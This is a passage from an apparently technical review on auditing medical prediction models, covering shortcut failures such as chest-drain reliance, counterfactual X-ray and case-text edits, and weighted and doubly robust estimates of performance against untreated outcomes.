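A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labeled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had one. The AUROC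 was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, so the classifier did worse on untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening. The overall AUROC of 0.87 hid this gap because 80% of the cases had drains.

Grouping the pneumothorax images by the classifier's internal features, with a simple clustering program and no drain labels, produced much the same division. In the group with few errors, 84% of the images had drains, compared with 17% in the group with many. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the original result, using a second model to label the drains. The dataset's labels remain a concern because they include positive labels on images taken after treatment. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites this as a reason to repeat its main analysis on a dataset in which a radiologist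 had outlined every collapse.

However, the 0.94 and 0.77 come from different patients. Doctors may leave a small collapse without a drain, and a small collapse is harder to see, so the size of the collapse may explain part of the gap. Editing a single image avoids this problem because the patient stays the same.

### Removing the disease and keeping the treatment

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) erased the collapsed lung from X-rays while leaving the drain in place. It used a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. The program converts a real X-ray into noise, then regenerates it from a text prompt describing a normal chest. It uses two masks, which are outlines drawn on the image. The prompt steers the result inside the *edit mask*, which covers the collapse, while the program restores the original at every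 step inside the *keep mask*, which covers the drain. The rest of the image can change slightly so that the edit blends in.

The keep mask is needed because the image generator learned from 487,680 X-rays in which drains and collapsed lungs tend to occur together, so it learned the same association as the classifier under test. LANCE, an earlier editing method without masks, sometimes removed the drain along with the collapse.

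In causal terms, removing both the collapsed lung and the drain is the more faithful counterfactual, because a patient whose lung had never collapsed would not have needed a drain. But a classifier that only detects drains would correctly report no collapse on such an image, and the test would miss the shortcut. To expose it, the auditor has to remove the collapse and keep the drain. The resulting image is still realistic, because a drain can stay in after the lung has re-expanded, and doctors then need to know whether the collapse has resolved. Images with a drain but no collapse make up 1% of CANDID-PTX, the dataset used for this experiment, and its test set contained only 16. The program produced 628 more.

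| Classifier | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CANDID-PTX to detect collapse | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained on other data, also to outline collapses and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

None of the edited images should show a collapsed lung, so the first classifier's 17.9% accuracy means it reported a nonexistent collapse in about 82% of them. The second classifier is a check on image quality, because it should also have failed if the editing had left marks that resembled a collapsed lung. The cleanest comparison is between the first classifier's accuracy and the second's 81.7% on the same edited images, because the real test set also contains patients whose lungs had collapsed.

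Pérez-García and colleagues attribute the second classifier's 12-point drop to some remaining dependence on drains, though imperfect edits could also explain part of it. They discarded edits when a separate model gave a low score for how well the change in the image matched the change in the text. They acknowledge that this model may be biased and that its score does not detect the kinds of damage earlier editing methods cause.

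### Edits that change more than intended

Someone has to provide the masks for each image, which limits the method's use. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) edited X-rays using only a text prompt. They took images with no recorded abnormality, added one disease, and checked whether four published models raised their predictions for *other* diseases. To compare models with different scales, they converted each prediction to its percentile among that model's predictions for the whole cohort.

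In the ElixrB model, predictions of pneumonia and of fluid in the lungs (edema) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when the program added other diseases. In Ark+, adding a lung mass raised predictions for all the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. These increases may reflect only small changes in probability, because if most of a model's predictions are close to zero, a small increase can move an image past half the cohort.

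Two readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. They saw no real X-rays for comparison, so nobody knows how many real ones they would have called artificial. The requested disease was visible in 89% to 99% of images for six of the eight diseases tried, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules. The researchers dropped those two from the later tests.

The unrequested changes are more serious. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images edited to add edema, and in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other diseases. A model that predicts an enlarged heart after the program adds a lung mass may therefore be reading the image correctly. Cooke and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing predictions with the readers' findings on the edited images, but they acknowledge that an edit may contain changes too subtle for a person to see. These edits added diseases,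 not treatments, but a program used to insert a chest drain could also add other signs of illness.

### Building the causal model into the image generator

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) applies the three steps of a structural causal model to whole images. Its generator, RadCF, treats each X-ray as the product of four recorded causes (the patient's age and sex, the direction of the X-ray beam, and any effusion of fluid around the lungs) plus noise that represents everything else about the patient. To edit an image, the program runs the generator backwards to recover the noise, changes one cause, and runs the generator forwards with the same noise.

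The direction of the X-ray beam, called the view, partly reflects how staff care for the patient. When patients are too ill to stand, staff usually X-ray them in bed, with the beam passing from front to back. For patients who can stand, it passes from back to front. A classifier can therefore use the view to infer how ill a patient is, much as the survival models in Boston used the hour of a blood test.

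The researchers trained effusion classifiers on ten datasets, each with a stronger artificial link between view and effusion than the last. At the strongest level, 81% of the standing images showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of the bedside images. This is the reverse of the usual clinical pattern, but it tests the method equally well. When RadCF switched the view, the share of predictions that changed rose with the strength of the link, from 11% to 47%. The AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 across the ten datasets, so an evaluator looking only at one classifier's accuracy could easily have missed the problem. Small shifts, mirroring and color changes, which did not alter the view, did not produce this rise.

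Xing and colleagues checked whether an edit that changes nothing returns the original image and whether reversing an edit restores it. They also used separate classifiers to check that only the intended feature changed. After the view edits, the view classifier detected the requested view in 99.6% of images, but the effusion classifier's output matched the original effusion status in only 72.6%. Because the effusion classifier also makes mistakes on real X-rays (AUROC 0.81 to 0.86), it is unclear how many edits added or removed fluid.

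Comparing ten datasets largely avoids this uncertainty, because the same editing program was used for all of them and its faults cannot easily explain a steady rise. An auditor with a single hospital model cannot make this comparison, so if 20% of the model's predictions changed, the auditor could not tell how much came from a shortcut and how much from unintended changes to the images.

Small objects are harder to edit than the overall view. In a Brazilian dataset, RadCF's attempts to add or remove support devices succeeded 73% of the time, according to the checking classifier. When a removal fails, the device stays in the image and the prediction may not change, so a model that depends on devices can appear to ignore them. The measured success rate also depends on the checking classifier, ranging from 32% to 47% across six public classifiers for the same effusion edits.

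The method also assumes that no hidden common cause affects both a recorded cause and the appearance of the image. For example, frailty might keep patients in bed and also thin their muscles. If nobody recorded frailty, the generator could learn that bedside X-rays show thin muscles, and switching the view to "bedside" would also thin the muscles in the generated image. A classifier whose predictions depend on muscle would then seem to depend on the view.

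This assumption cannot be tested from images and labels alone, but Xing and colleagues checked for one sign that it had failed. The recovered noise should contain no information about the recorded causes, but a simple classifier could identify the original view from the noise with an AUROC of 0.967, where 0.5 would mean that no such information was left. The AUROC was 0.761 for sex and 0.571 for effusion. They therefore describe their images as counterfactuals relative to the fitted generator, with no guarantee that they show what the patient's X-ray would have looked like.

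### Altering case descriptions for language models

Case descriptions are much easier to edit than X-rays. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, tested five open language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 900 cases from three datasets. They split each case into separate facts, such as symptoms, medical history and findings that the patient did *not* have. In the largest dataset, they selected eight facts per case and ran the model on every combination of them, hiding the rest. For each combination T, they calculated a margin:

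v(T) = log probability of the diagnosis − log probability of its closest rival

The margin can change substantially even when the final answer stays the same. In one case, removing a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness, lowered the margin for that diagnosis by 9.50 in the model Qwen. The probability of the diagnosis relative to its closest rival fell by a factor of about 13,000, but it was still the model's first choice. In BioMistral, the margin fell by 6.13, which was enough to change the answer. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often a diagnosis depends on one fact in this way.

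Running every combination also reveals facts that matter only together. For two facts a and b, the joint effect is

I(a, b) = v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

Five medical reviewers judged 130 of the strongest effects without knowing which model had produced them. They considered 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. In all 11 invalid effects, the absence of something had increased support for a diagnosis, as when "no recent travel" increased support for an asthma flare-up. Testing one fact at a time would have found none of the 11, and testing pairs would have found 4. This comparison favors the three-way search because that search supplied the 11 cases, but it still shows that single edits can miss a fault.

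Hiding a fact also differs from reversing it. Liao and colleagues point out that deleting "no chest pain" does not tell the model that the patient has chest pain. Other tests replace one fact with another so that the correct diagnosis changes. *MedEinst* (2026) includes a pair of cases with identical symptoms in which the patient's history changes from a collapsed lung to a blood clot in a deep vein. *MamaBench* (2026), a set of maternal and child health cases, calls it "diagnostic fixation" when a model diagnoses the original case correctly but gives the same answer after the edit has made it wrong. Clinicians reviewed the edited cases, so an unchanged answer counts as an error and not merely as evidence of which facts the model uses.

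Designing such a pair for a treatment is harder. An auditor could add "the doctor has started antibiotics" to a case and leave the symptoms unchanged. The patient's illness would be the same, but a sensible reader might still consider infection more likely because a doctor apparently suspected it. Unlike the X-ray with a leftover drain, this edit has no single correct answer, so the auditor has to decide beforehand whether the model should use the doctor's suspicion. A model meant to warn doctors before they suspect anything should not use it.

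Language models can also write the edits, but someone has to check them. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models had to make the smallest realistic edit that would change a case's answer. The researchers rejected edits that altered too many details, left the answer unchanged, or stated the new answer without supporting it.

### Impossible records and leftover clues

A flip can create a patient unlike anyone in the training data. If the auditor lowers the blood pressure in an admission note to a dangerous level and leaves the description of a comfortable patient, the model's response may reflect the contradiction more than the blood pressure. Treatments raise the same difficulty because doctors usually change several settings together. *Intervention Granularity Matters* (2026) compares editing one setting with editing a coherent bundle of treatments, in a model that predicts a patient's condition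 an hour later. A bundle changes more of the input and could get a larger response for that reason alone, so the researchers fitted

response = β₀ + β₁ × (size of the edit) + β₂ × (1 for a bundle, 0 for a single setting) + error

The coefficient β₂ measures how much more the model's prediction changes for a bundle than for other edits of the same size. As with the asthma flip, this comparison uses only the model's own predictions, so it cannot show which response is medically correct.

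Neutral edits, which leave the fact unchanged, help show whether a model is responding to the fact or to the editing itself. *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* also scaled the recorded waves to 0.6 or 1.6 times their height, which leaves the heart rate unchanged. If a model reports a different heart rate after such an edit, it is responding to something other than heart rate. Copying errors also need checking. About 5% of the vital signs that a language model extracted for *DeVisE* were wrong before they were corrected by hand.

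After the auditor changes one input, other inputs may still carry the original information. In the earlier inhaler example, the model divides the asthma effect equally between the asthma entry and the inhaler prescription. Changing only the asthma entry raises the prediction from 7.4% to 8.3%, which is about half the full effect. If the model had put the whole effect on the inhaler, changing the asthma entry would not affect the prediction, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model ignores asthma. Changing both entries raises the prediction to 9.3%, but the auditor first has to learn from the causal graph, or from the doctors who prescribe the inhaler, that it is a stand-in for asthma.

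## Measuring accuracy against the outcomes patients would have had without treatment

Changing a fact in a patient's record shows how a model uses that fact, but not whether its prediction is right. For a score meant to estimate risk without treatment, the auditor has to compare the predictions with the outcomes that would have occurred if nobody had received the treatment. A model's accuracy against those outcomes is its *counterfactual performance*.

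Developers have rarely measured how accurately their models predict the outcomes patients would have had without treatment. Keogh and Van Geloven (2024) pointed out in *Prediction Under Interventions* that none of the 13 methods papers in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* had assessed how well its predictions performed.

### Why the two obvious evaluations mislead

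The usual evaluation against recorded outcomes favored the model with the asthma rule because treatment had prevented many of the deaths that the correct model predicted. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) give the example of a model that perfectly predicts which students will fail an exam without a tutor. If the school tutors some of these students and they pass, the usual evaluation counts them as false alarms, although they would have failed without the tutor.

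Scoring only the untreated patients uses outcomes that occurred without treatment, but these patients don't represent the whole cohort. Asthmatic patients make up 10% of the invented cohort and only 1.2% of those who stayed out of intensive care (100 of 8,200). The model with the asthma rule predicts 761 deaths among these 8,200 patients, and 830 occur, giving an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.09, which looks like a slight underestimate. If the whole cohort had gone without intensive care, the ratio would have been 1.21.

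An auditor who looked at the untreated asthmatic patients separately would find the problem, because the model predicts 7.4 deaths among them and 20 occur. This works because only asthma affects who gets intensive care in the invented hospital. In real records, dozens of facts affect treatment, and there are too few patients to check every combination separately.

### Weighting the untreated patients

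*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects the mix of untreated patients by weighting each one to also represent similar patients who were treated. If one in ten asthmatic patients stays out of intensive care, each asthmatic patient outside intensive care counts as ten.

Let π(x) be the probability that a patient with recorded facts x receives treatment, P(A = 1 | X = x). An untreated patient gets the weight

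w(x) = 1 / (1 − π(x))

and a treated patient gets a weight of zero. To see why this works, let s be the model's score and let L(Y, s) be any measure of the error for one patient, such as the squared difference between outcome and score. An untreated patient's recorded outcome is Y(0), so among patients with facts x,

E[(1 − A) × L(Y, s) | X = x] = (1 − π(x)) × E[L(Y(0), s) | X = x]

Splitting the left side into these two factors assumes there is no unmeasured confounding. Multiplying by w(x) cancels 1 − π(x) and leaves the average error against the untreated outcomes. Averaging over all patients then gives E[L(Y(0), s)], the error the auditor wants.

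The weight is defined only if 1 − π(x) is above zero. Coston and colleagues note that only this half of the overlap requirement matters here. Patients who never receive the treatment are not a problem, because their untreated outcomes are on record.

Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025) point out in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* that the derivation does not require the score to be accurate, or even to have been designed to measure untreated risk. The method therefore also works on commercial models. The weights can also use variables that are not in the score, which matters when doctors base treatment decisions on those variables.

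In practice, the auditor estimates π(x) by fitting a model of who received treatment, often a logistic regression. In the invented cohort, it can be read from the table:

| Invented cohort | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients outside intensive care | 100 | 8,100 |
| Chance of staying outside | 10% | 90% |
| Weight | 10 | 1.11 |
| Deaths outside intensive care | 20 | 810 |
| Weighted deaths | 200 | 900 |
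| Deaths predicted by the model with the asthma rule | 74 | 837 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 2.70 | 1.08 |

The weighted deaths add up to 1,100, which is how many of the 10,000 patients would have died without intensive care. The model has a ratio of exactly 1 in both groups when measured against the recorded outcomes, but it understates asthmatic patients' risk by a factor of 2.7 when measured against the outcomes without intensive care.

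That factor depends on 20 deaths, each of which counts ten times. A 95% confidence interval for the untreated risk runs from about 12% to 28%, so the ratio could be from 1.6 to 3.8, and even 1.6 would be enough to reject the rule.

### Weighted formulas for three measures

Auditors usually report calibration, overall error and AUROC. Each has a weighted version.

**Calibration** uses a weighted version of the observed-to-expected ratio:

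observed-to-expected ratio = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ sᵢ

The sum in the numerator covers the untreated patients, and the sum in the denominator covers everyone. The auditor should repeat the calculation within bands of predicted risk and within groups such as patients with asthma, because most of the error does not show in the overall ratio of 1.21.

**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between outcome and prediction, so lower is better:

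Brier score = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ(Yᵢ − sᵢ)²

The sum covers the untreated patients, but n is the number of patients in the whole cohort.

**AUROC** compares every untreated patient *i* who died with every untreated patient *j* who survived:

AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ c(sᵢ, sⱼ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ

Here c is 1 if the patient who died had the higher score, ½ if the scores were equal and 0 otherwise.

The invented cohort has 200 weighted deaths and 800 weighted survivors with asthma, and 900 weighted deaths and 8,100 weighted survivors without it. That makes 9.79 million pairs of one death and one survivor. The model with the asthma rule ranks 720,000 of them correctly (a death without asthma against a survivor with it) and 1.62 million wrongly. The other 7.45 million are ties, which count as half. Its AUROC is (720,000 + 3,725,000) / 9,790,000, or 0.45.

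| Invented cohort | Model with the asthma rule | Model with the true untreated risks |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, recorded outcomes | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| AUROC, untreated outcomes | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Brier score, recorded outcomes | 0.0828 | 0.0844 |
| Brier score, untreated outcomes | 0.0986 | 0.0970 |

The right model now scores better on both measures. But the Brier scores differ by less than 2%, because the two models nearly agree about the 9,000 patients without asthma. A tiny difference in overall error can hide a dangerous error in a small group, so calibration within groups is more useful than either overall measure for finding treatment-driven rules.

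### Outcome models and doubly robust estimates

Instead of weighting, an auditor can fit a second model, m(x), to the untreated patients and use it to estimate every patient's risk without treatment. The sum of m(x) over the cohort is the expected number of deaths without treatment. For AUROC, each patient counts as m(x) of a death and 1 − m(x) of a survivor. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) uses weights of this kind to estimate, from people who received an intervention, what the AUROC would have been without it.

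This method usually gives steadier estimates than weighting, but it checks one model's predictions against another's. If the second model is also wrong about the effect of asthma, the audit can fail to flag the rule.

A *doubly robust* estimate combines the two methods. For each patient, it replaces the missing untreated outcome with

φᵢ = m(Xᵢ) + (1 − Aᵢ) × wᵢ × (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ))

The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model's estimate and corrects it using the weighted errors that model makes on untreated patients. The result is right on average if either the outcome model or the treatment model is right.

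The 1,000 invented asthmatic patients show how. Suppose the faulty outcome model ignores asthma and gives everyone an untreated risk of 10%, and the faulty treatment model gives everyone the cohort's average chance of staying out of intensive care, 82%. The weight is then 1.22 instead of 10. These are the estimated deaths among the asthmatic patients without intensive care, where the true number is 200:

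| Faulty model | Weighting | Outcome model | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Treatment model | 24 | 200 | 200 |
| Outcome model | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Both | 24 | 100 | 112 |

In the third row, the outcome model predicts 10 deaths among the 100 untreated asthmatic patients, but 20 occur. The 10 extra deaths, each with a weight of 10, add the missing 100 deaths. In the last row, the same 10 deaths each have a weight of 1.22 and add only about 12. Double robustness protects against poorly fitted models, but not when both models omit a variable they need.

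Coston and colleagues put φ in place of the outcome in the formulas for calibration and for three measures that depend on an alert threshold. Let Fᵢ be 1 if the model flags patient *i* and 0 if it does not. Then

- recall, the share of deaths that the model flags, is Σ Fᵢφᵢ / Σ φᵢ
- precision, the share of flagged patients who die, is Σ Fᵢφᵢ / Σ Fᵢ
- the false-positive rate, the share of survivors that the model flags, is Σ Fᵢ(1 − φᵢ) / Σ (1 − φᵢ)

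If the invented hospital flagged everyone with a predicted risk above 8%, the model with the asthma rule would flag no asthmatic patients. Its recall would be 92% against the recorded deaths (837 of 911) but 82% against the deaths that would occur without intensive care (900 of 1,100).

Boyer and colleagues tested the estimators in 10,000 simulations, each with 1,000 people, about 55% of whom received treatment. The true AUROC without treatment was 0.784, but estimates from the recorded outcomes averaged 0.742. With well-fitted models, all three counterfactual methods came within 0.002 of the true value. A faulty treatment model lowered the weighted estimate to 0.762, and a faulty outcome model lowered the outcome-model estimate to 0.777. The doubly robust estimate stayed at 0.782 or 0.783 in both cases.

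The weighted estimate also varied the most between simulations, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, which is about as large as the bias that weighting removed. In a single dataset of that size, the weighted AUROC could easily be further from the truth than the ordinary one.

### Two applications to real records

Coston and colleagues applied the doubly robust method to more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A worker decides whether to investigate each call, and the investigation serves as the treatment in this analysis. The outcome was another referral to the hotline within six months. Earlier models had predicted whether the county would place the child outside the home, but placement happens only after an investigation, so the records contain no placements for calls that nobody investigated. An auditor of a clinical model also has to choose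 an outcome that untreated patients can have.

An ordinary model appeared better against the recorded outcomes than a model of untreated risk, which was trained on the calls that nobody investigated. The two appeared equal on the uninvestigated calls. Under a doubly robust evaluation, the model of untreated risk ranked cases better and was well calibrated, while the ordinary model underestimated risk.

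Since nobody knew the untreated outcomes, Coston and colleagues also checked how well the models identified children whom social workers later placed outside their homes, presumably those at the greatest risk. If each model had selected half of all calls for investigation, the ordinary model would have missed nearly half of these children, and the other model would have missed 27%. The AUROC for predicting placement was 0.48 for the ordinary model and 0.62 for the other.

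This support is useful because it does not depend on the weights, but it assumes that social workers judge risk well, and it concerns a different outcome from the one the models predicted. It shows that the ordinary model ranked some very worrying cases too low, but not that the other model's risk estimates were correct.

Boyer and colleagues studied heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease among 4,149 Americans who were not taking statins at the start of the study. They wanted to estimate what the ten-year risk would have been if nobody had started taking statins. They fitted an ordinary model and a second model weighted to represent people who stayed off statins, and tested both on half of the participants.

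| Evaluation | AUROC, ordinary model | AUROC, weighted model | Brier score, ordinary model | Brier score, weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 0.710 | 0.708 | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Outcome model | 0.719 | 0.727 | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| Weighting | 0.753 | 0.778 | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| Doubly robust | 0.740 | 0.751 | 0.090 | 0.087 |

The ordinary model performed better on the recorded outcomes, while the weighted model performed better on all three estimates of statin-free performance. (The article's text describes the statin-free AUROCs as lower than the ordinary ones, but its table shows them as higher.) The ordinary model generally underestimated the statin-free risk, as expected if statins had prevented some events.

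The differences between the models are small compared with the uncertainty. The doubly robust AUROCs differ by 0.011, and each has a standard error of 0.023. The three methods should agree if their treatment and outcome models are right, but their estimates for the ordinary model range from 0.719 to 0.753. Boyer and colleagues concluded that at least one of these auxiliary models was probably wrong. An auditor should run all three methods because a single estimate can't show this kind of disagreement.

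### Comparing ways to repair the asthma rule

The same measures can show whether a repair has worked. This table compares the repairs available to the Pittsburgh investigators with a model trained to predict untreated risk. All ratios and AUROCs refer to outcomes without intensive care.

| Repair in the invented cohort | Predicted risk, asthma | Predicted risk, others | Ratio, asthma | Ratio, others | AUROC |
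|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 9.3% | 2.70 | 1.08 | 0.45 |
| Retrain without asthmatic patients | 9.3% | 9.3% | 2.15 | 1.08 | 0.50 |
| Delete the asthma input and retrain | 9.11% | 9.11% | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Reverse the sign of the asthma term | 11.6% | 9.3% | 1.72 | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| Train for untreated risk | 20% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Deleting the asthma term still leaves a ratio of 2.20 among asthmatic patients. Reversing the term's sign does better, and the resulting model has the same AUROC as the correct model because both rank asthmatic patients above the others. Only calibration shows that the reversed term is still much too small. The size of the original error came from how the hospital treated patients, so the reversed value has no medical meaning.

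Deletion is even less effective when another input carries the same information. In the earlier example, where an inhaler prescription perfectly predicted asthma, the retrained model can assign the whole effect to the prescription and make the same predictions as before.

A model retrained without the asthma input can relearn part of the rule from an imperfect proxy, and an auditor who searches the model for an asthma term will miss it. Suppose 80% of asthmatic patients and 5% of the others have an inhaler, and the inhaler itself affects neither treatment nor survival. The retrained model predicts a risk of 8.1% for patients with an inhaler and 9.3% for those without. The ratio among asthmatic patients is then 2.40, which is worse than if the hospital had not recorded inhalers.

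When a model is trained to predict untreated risk, the inhaler becomes a useful stand-in for asthma. A model given data on inhalers but not asthma would predict 16.4% for patients with an inhaler and 10.2% for the others, and the ratio among asthmatic patients would fall to 1.32. The developers still need asthma data to calculate the training weights. Boyer and colleagues allow for this by separating the variables needed to control confounding from the smaller set the finished model uses.

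Coston and colleagues also tried adding treatment to the inputs of an ordinary model, but in their simulated data this did not properly account for the treatment's effect.

### Training a model for untreated risk

The simplest way to train such a model is to fit it only to untreated patients. Coston and colleagues did this for the hotline calls, but Schulam and Saria warned in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (2017) that untreated people differ from the patients who will receive a score. Van Geloven and colleagues later gave the same warning.

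The two positions are compatible. Training on untreated patients works if the inputs include everything that affects both treatment and outcome and the model fits their effects correctly. In the invented cohort, a model with asthma as an input learns the correct risks of 20% and 10%. A model without it learns the untreated patients' average risk of 10.1%, while the average for the whole cohort without intensive care is 11%. Weighting the training patients corrects this difference.

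Schulam and Saria, motivated by the asthma rule, built one of the early clinical models for untreated risk. They argued that the underlying fault lies in the training method, so repairing individual terms does not remove it. Their model predicts the future course of a measurement, such as a marker of how ill a patient is, from past measurements and treatments. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a curve and the uncertainty around it. During training, the model explicitly estimates the effect of each treatment, so it can predict the curve a patient would follow with no further treatment. They compared it with a conventional model of the same form that averaged over whatever treatment came next.

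They tested both on simulated patients observed for 24 hours, with the prediction made at 12 hours. Doctors followed different treatment rules under policies A and B, but both rules used only recorded information. Policy C broke the model's assumptions. Everyone in the test set had been treated under policy A until the prediction. The AUROC measured how well the scores identified patients who would become dangerously ill without further treatment.

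| Policy in the training data | Average change in score from policy A, ordinary model | Average change, untreated-risk model | AUROC, ordinary model | AUROC, untreated-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.853 | 0.872 |
| B | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| C | 0.162 | 0.128 | 0.806 | 0.829 |

The ordinary model's score for the same patient changed by an average of 8 points out of 100 only because the training hospital followed a different policy. The untreated-risk model's scores barely changed between policies A and B. Under policy C, it lost most of this advantage, and its ranking of patients became less stable than the ordinary model's.

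Schulam and Saria also fitted the model to the creatinine measurements of 428 intensive-care patients, some of whom received dialysis. They could measure its errors only for the dialysis that doctors had given, and they judged the predictions for other schedules by eye. Because a plausible-looking curve is weak evidence, this part illustrates the method but does not validate it.

### When treatment starts after the prediction

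The discussion so far has assumed that each patient either receives the treatment at the start or never receives it. Many treatments begin days or years after the prediction, often because the patient has got worse. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* notes that the common remedy, ending a patient's follow-up when treatment starts, assumes that the start of treatment carries no information about the patient's prospects.

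That assumption fails in this invented ward. On the first day, 1,000 patients are outside intensive care. By the second day, 200 have deteriorated, and doctors move 160 of these to intensive care. Without intensive care, half of the deteriorated patients and 5% of the stable ones would die, giving 140 deaths and an untreated risk of 14%. If the auditor drops the 160 patients who moved, 840 remain. Of these, 20 deteriorated patients and 40 stable ones die, giving a risk of 7.1%.

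Weighting recovers the right figure. A deteriorated patient had a one-in-five chance of staying on the ward, so each one who stayed has a weight of 5. The 20 deaths among them become 100, and the 40 deaths among stable patients bring the total to 140. The weights depend on deterioration on the second day, which a score calculated on the first day cannot include, so the auditor needs more information than the model uses.

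Keogh and Van Geloven developed this approach for treatment that can start at any of a series of visits. The auditor first chooses a treatment strategy, such as never starting treatment, and ends each patient's follow-up when the patient departs from it. They call this *artificial censoring*. A patient who is still following the strategy at time *t* gets the weight

w(t) = 1 / (p₀ × p₁ × … × pₖ)

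where each p is the probability of remaining on the strategy at one visit, given the patient's history up to that visit, and visit k is the latest one before *t*. A patient with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 at three visits has a weight of 1/0.36, or 2.8. The auditor should estimate these probabilities in the data used for testing, because doctors there may treat patients differently from doctors in the data used to develop the model.

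The auditor then uses the weighted records to calculate the same three kinds of measure as before. For calibration, the auditor uses a weighted survival curve to estimate the proportion of patients who have the outcome by a chosen date, and compares it with the average prediction. The Brier score uses patients whose outcome by that date is known. Keogh and Van Geloven mainly use the *c-index* instead of AUROC. This is the chance that, of two patients, the one who has the outcome earlier had the higher predicted risk. Each pair's weight is the product of the two patients' weights at the time of the earlier outcome. If some patients leave the study for unrelated reasons, a further weight corrects for that.

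The simulations compared results from a perfect test set, in which everyone followed the chosen strategy, with two estimates from ordinary records. One estimate used the weights, and the other used only patients who had followed the strategy. When the model was correct, the weighted estimates agreed with the perfect test set. Using only the subset made the same model look poorly calibrated for patients who never started treatment, and made its ranking look better than it was.

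The weighted method also detected models that the investigators had deliberately made less accurate. When the development data had a higher underlying rate of the outcome, the weighted calibration correctly showed that the model overestimated risk. When the investigators added measurement error to an input, it showed that the highest and lowest predictions were too extreme. Deliberately breaking the method's assumptions biased the weighted estimates, mostly in calibration, but in one set of simulations they were still less biased than the subset estimates in 58 of 64 comparisons.

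Keogh and Van Geloven applied the method to 43,190 people on the American waiting list for a liver transplant. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. They developed the models on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest.

| Liver transplant models | No transplant | Immediate transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
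| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| C-index | 0.749 | 0.561 |

Average calibration was good under both strategies, although without a transplant the model underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones. The c-indexes differed much more. The model ranked patients fairly well by how they would do without a transplant but barely better than chance by how they would do with one, partly because the predicted risks after transplant covered a narrow range. A committee could use such a model to find the patients in most danger on the waiting list, but should not rely on it to choose between candidates by their prospects after surgery. A single accuracy figure for all patients would have mixed these two results.

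The test is less independent than it looks because the development and test patients came from the same registry. If transplant teams chose healthier patients using signs that the registry does not record, the predictions and the "observed" risks could be wrong in the same direction and still match.

### Scores that doctors recalculate after treatment

A score that is accurate at a patient's first visit can be wrong at the second because treatment has changed its inputs. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, using the records of 4 million British patients and models of ten-year cardiovascular risk.

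Their example is Jane, a 65-year-old woman with diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140 mmHg. Like PREDICT, the New Zealand model, an ordinary model predicts a higher risk for her with blood pressure drugs (17.7%) than without them (15.3%). A common correction is to set the drugs' effect in the model to the value found in trials. Her predicted risk then becomes 12.8% with the drugs and 17.3% without them.

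Suppose Jane starts the drugs and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. The repaired model now gives her a risk of 11.1% with the drugs and 15.0% without. The first figure includes the drugs' benefit twice, once through their fixed effect and again through the lower blood pressure they produced. The second figure is more worrying because it understates her risk if she stopped taking them.

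Sperrin and colleagues' simplest solution is to keep using her blood pressure from before treatment. The model then gives 13.0% with the drugs and 17.5% without them at both visits. This solution requires an untreated blood pressure for every patient, but the records lacked one for more than a third of those already taking the drugs, so the investigators had to estimate the missing values. They also assumed that blood pressure would not have changed by itself.

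They proposed a two-part model for patients considering several treatments or lifestyle changes. The first part is an ordinary prediction model that estimates risk at the first visit. The second adjusts that risk for later changes in blood pressure, weight and cholesterol, using effects taken mostly from published trials and reviews. An auditor can check any such model for double counting by entering the same patient before and after treatment. If nothing else has changed, the risk on treatment predicted at the first visit should match the risk predicted at the second.

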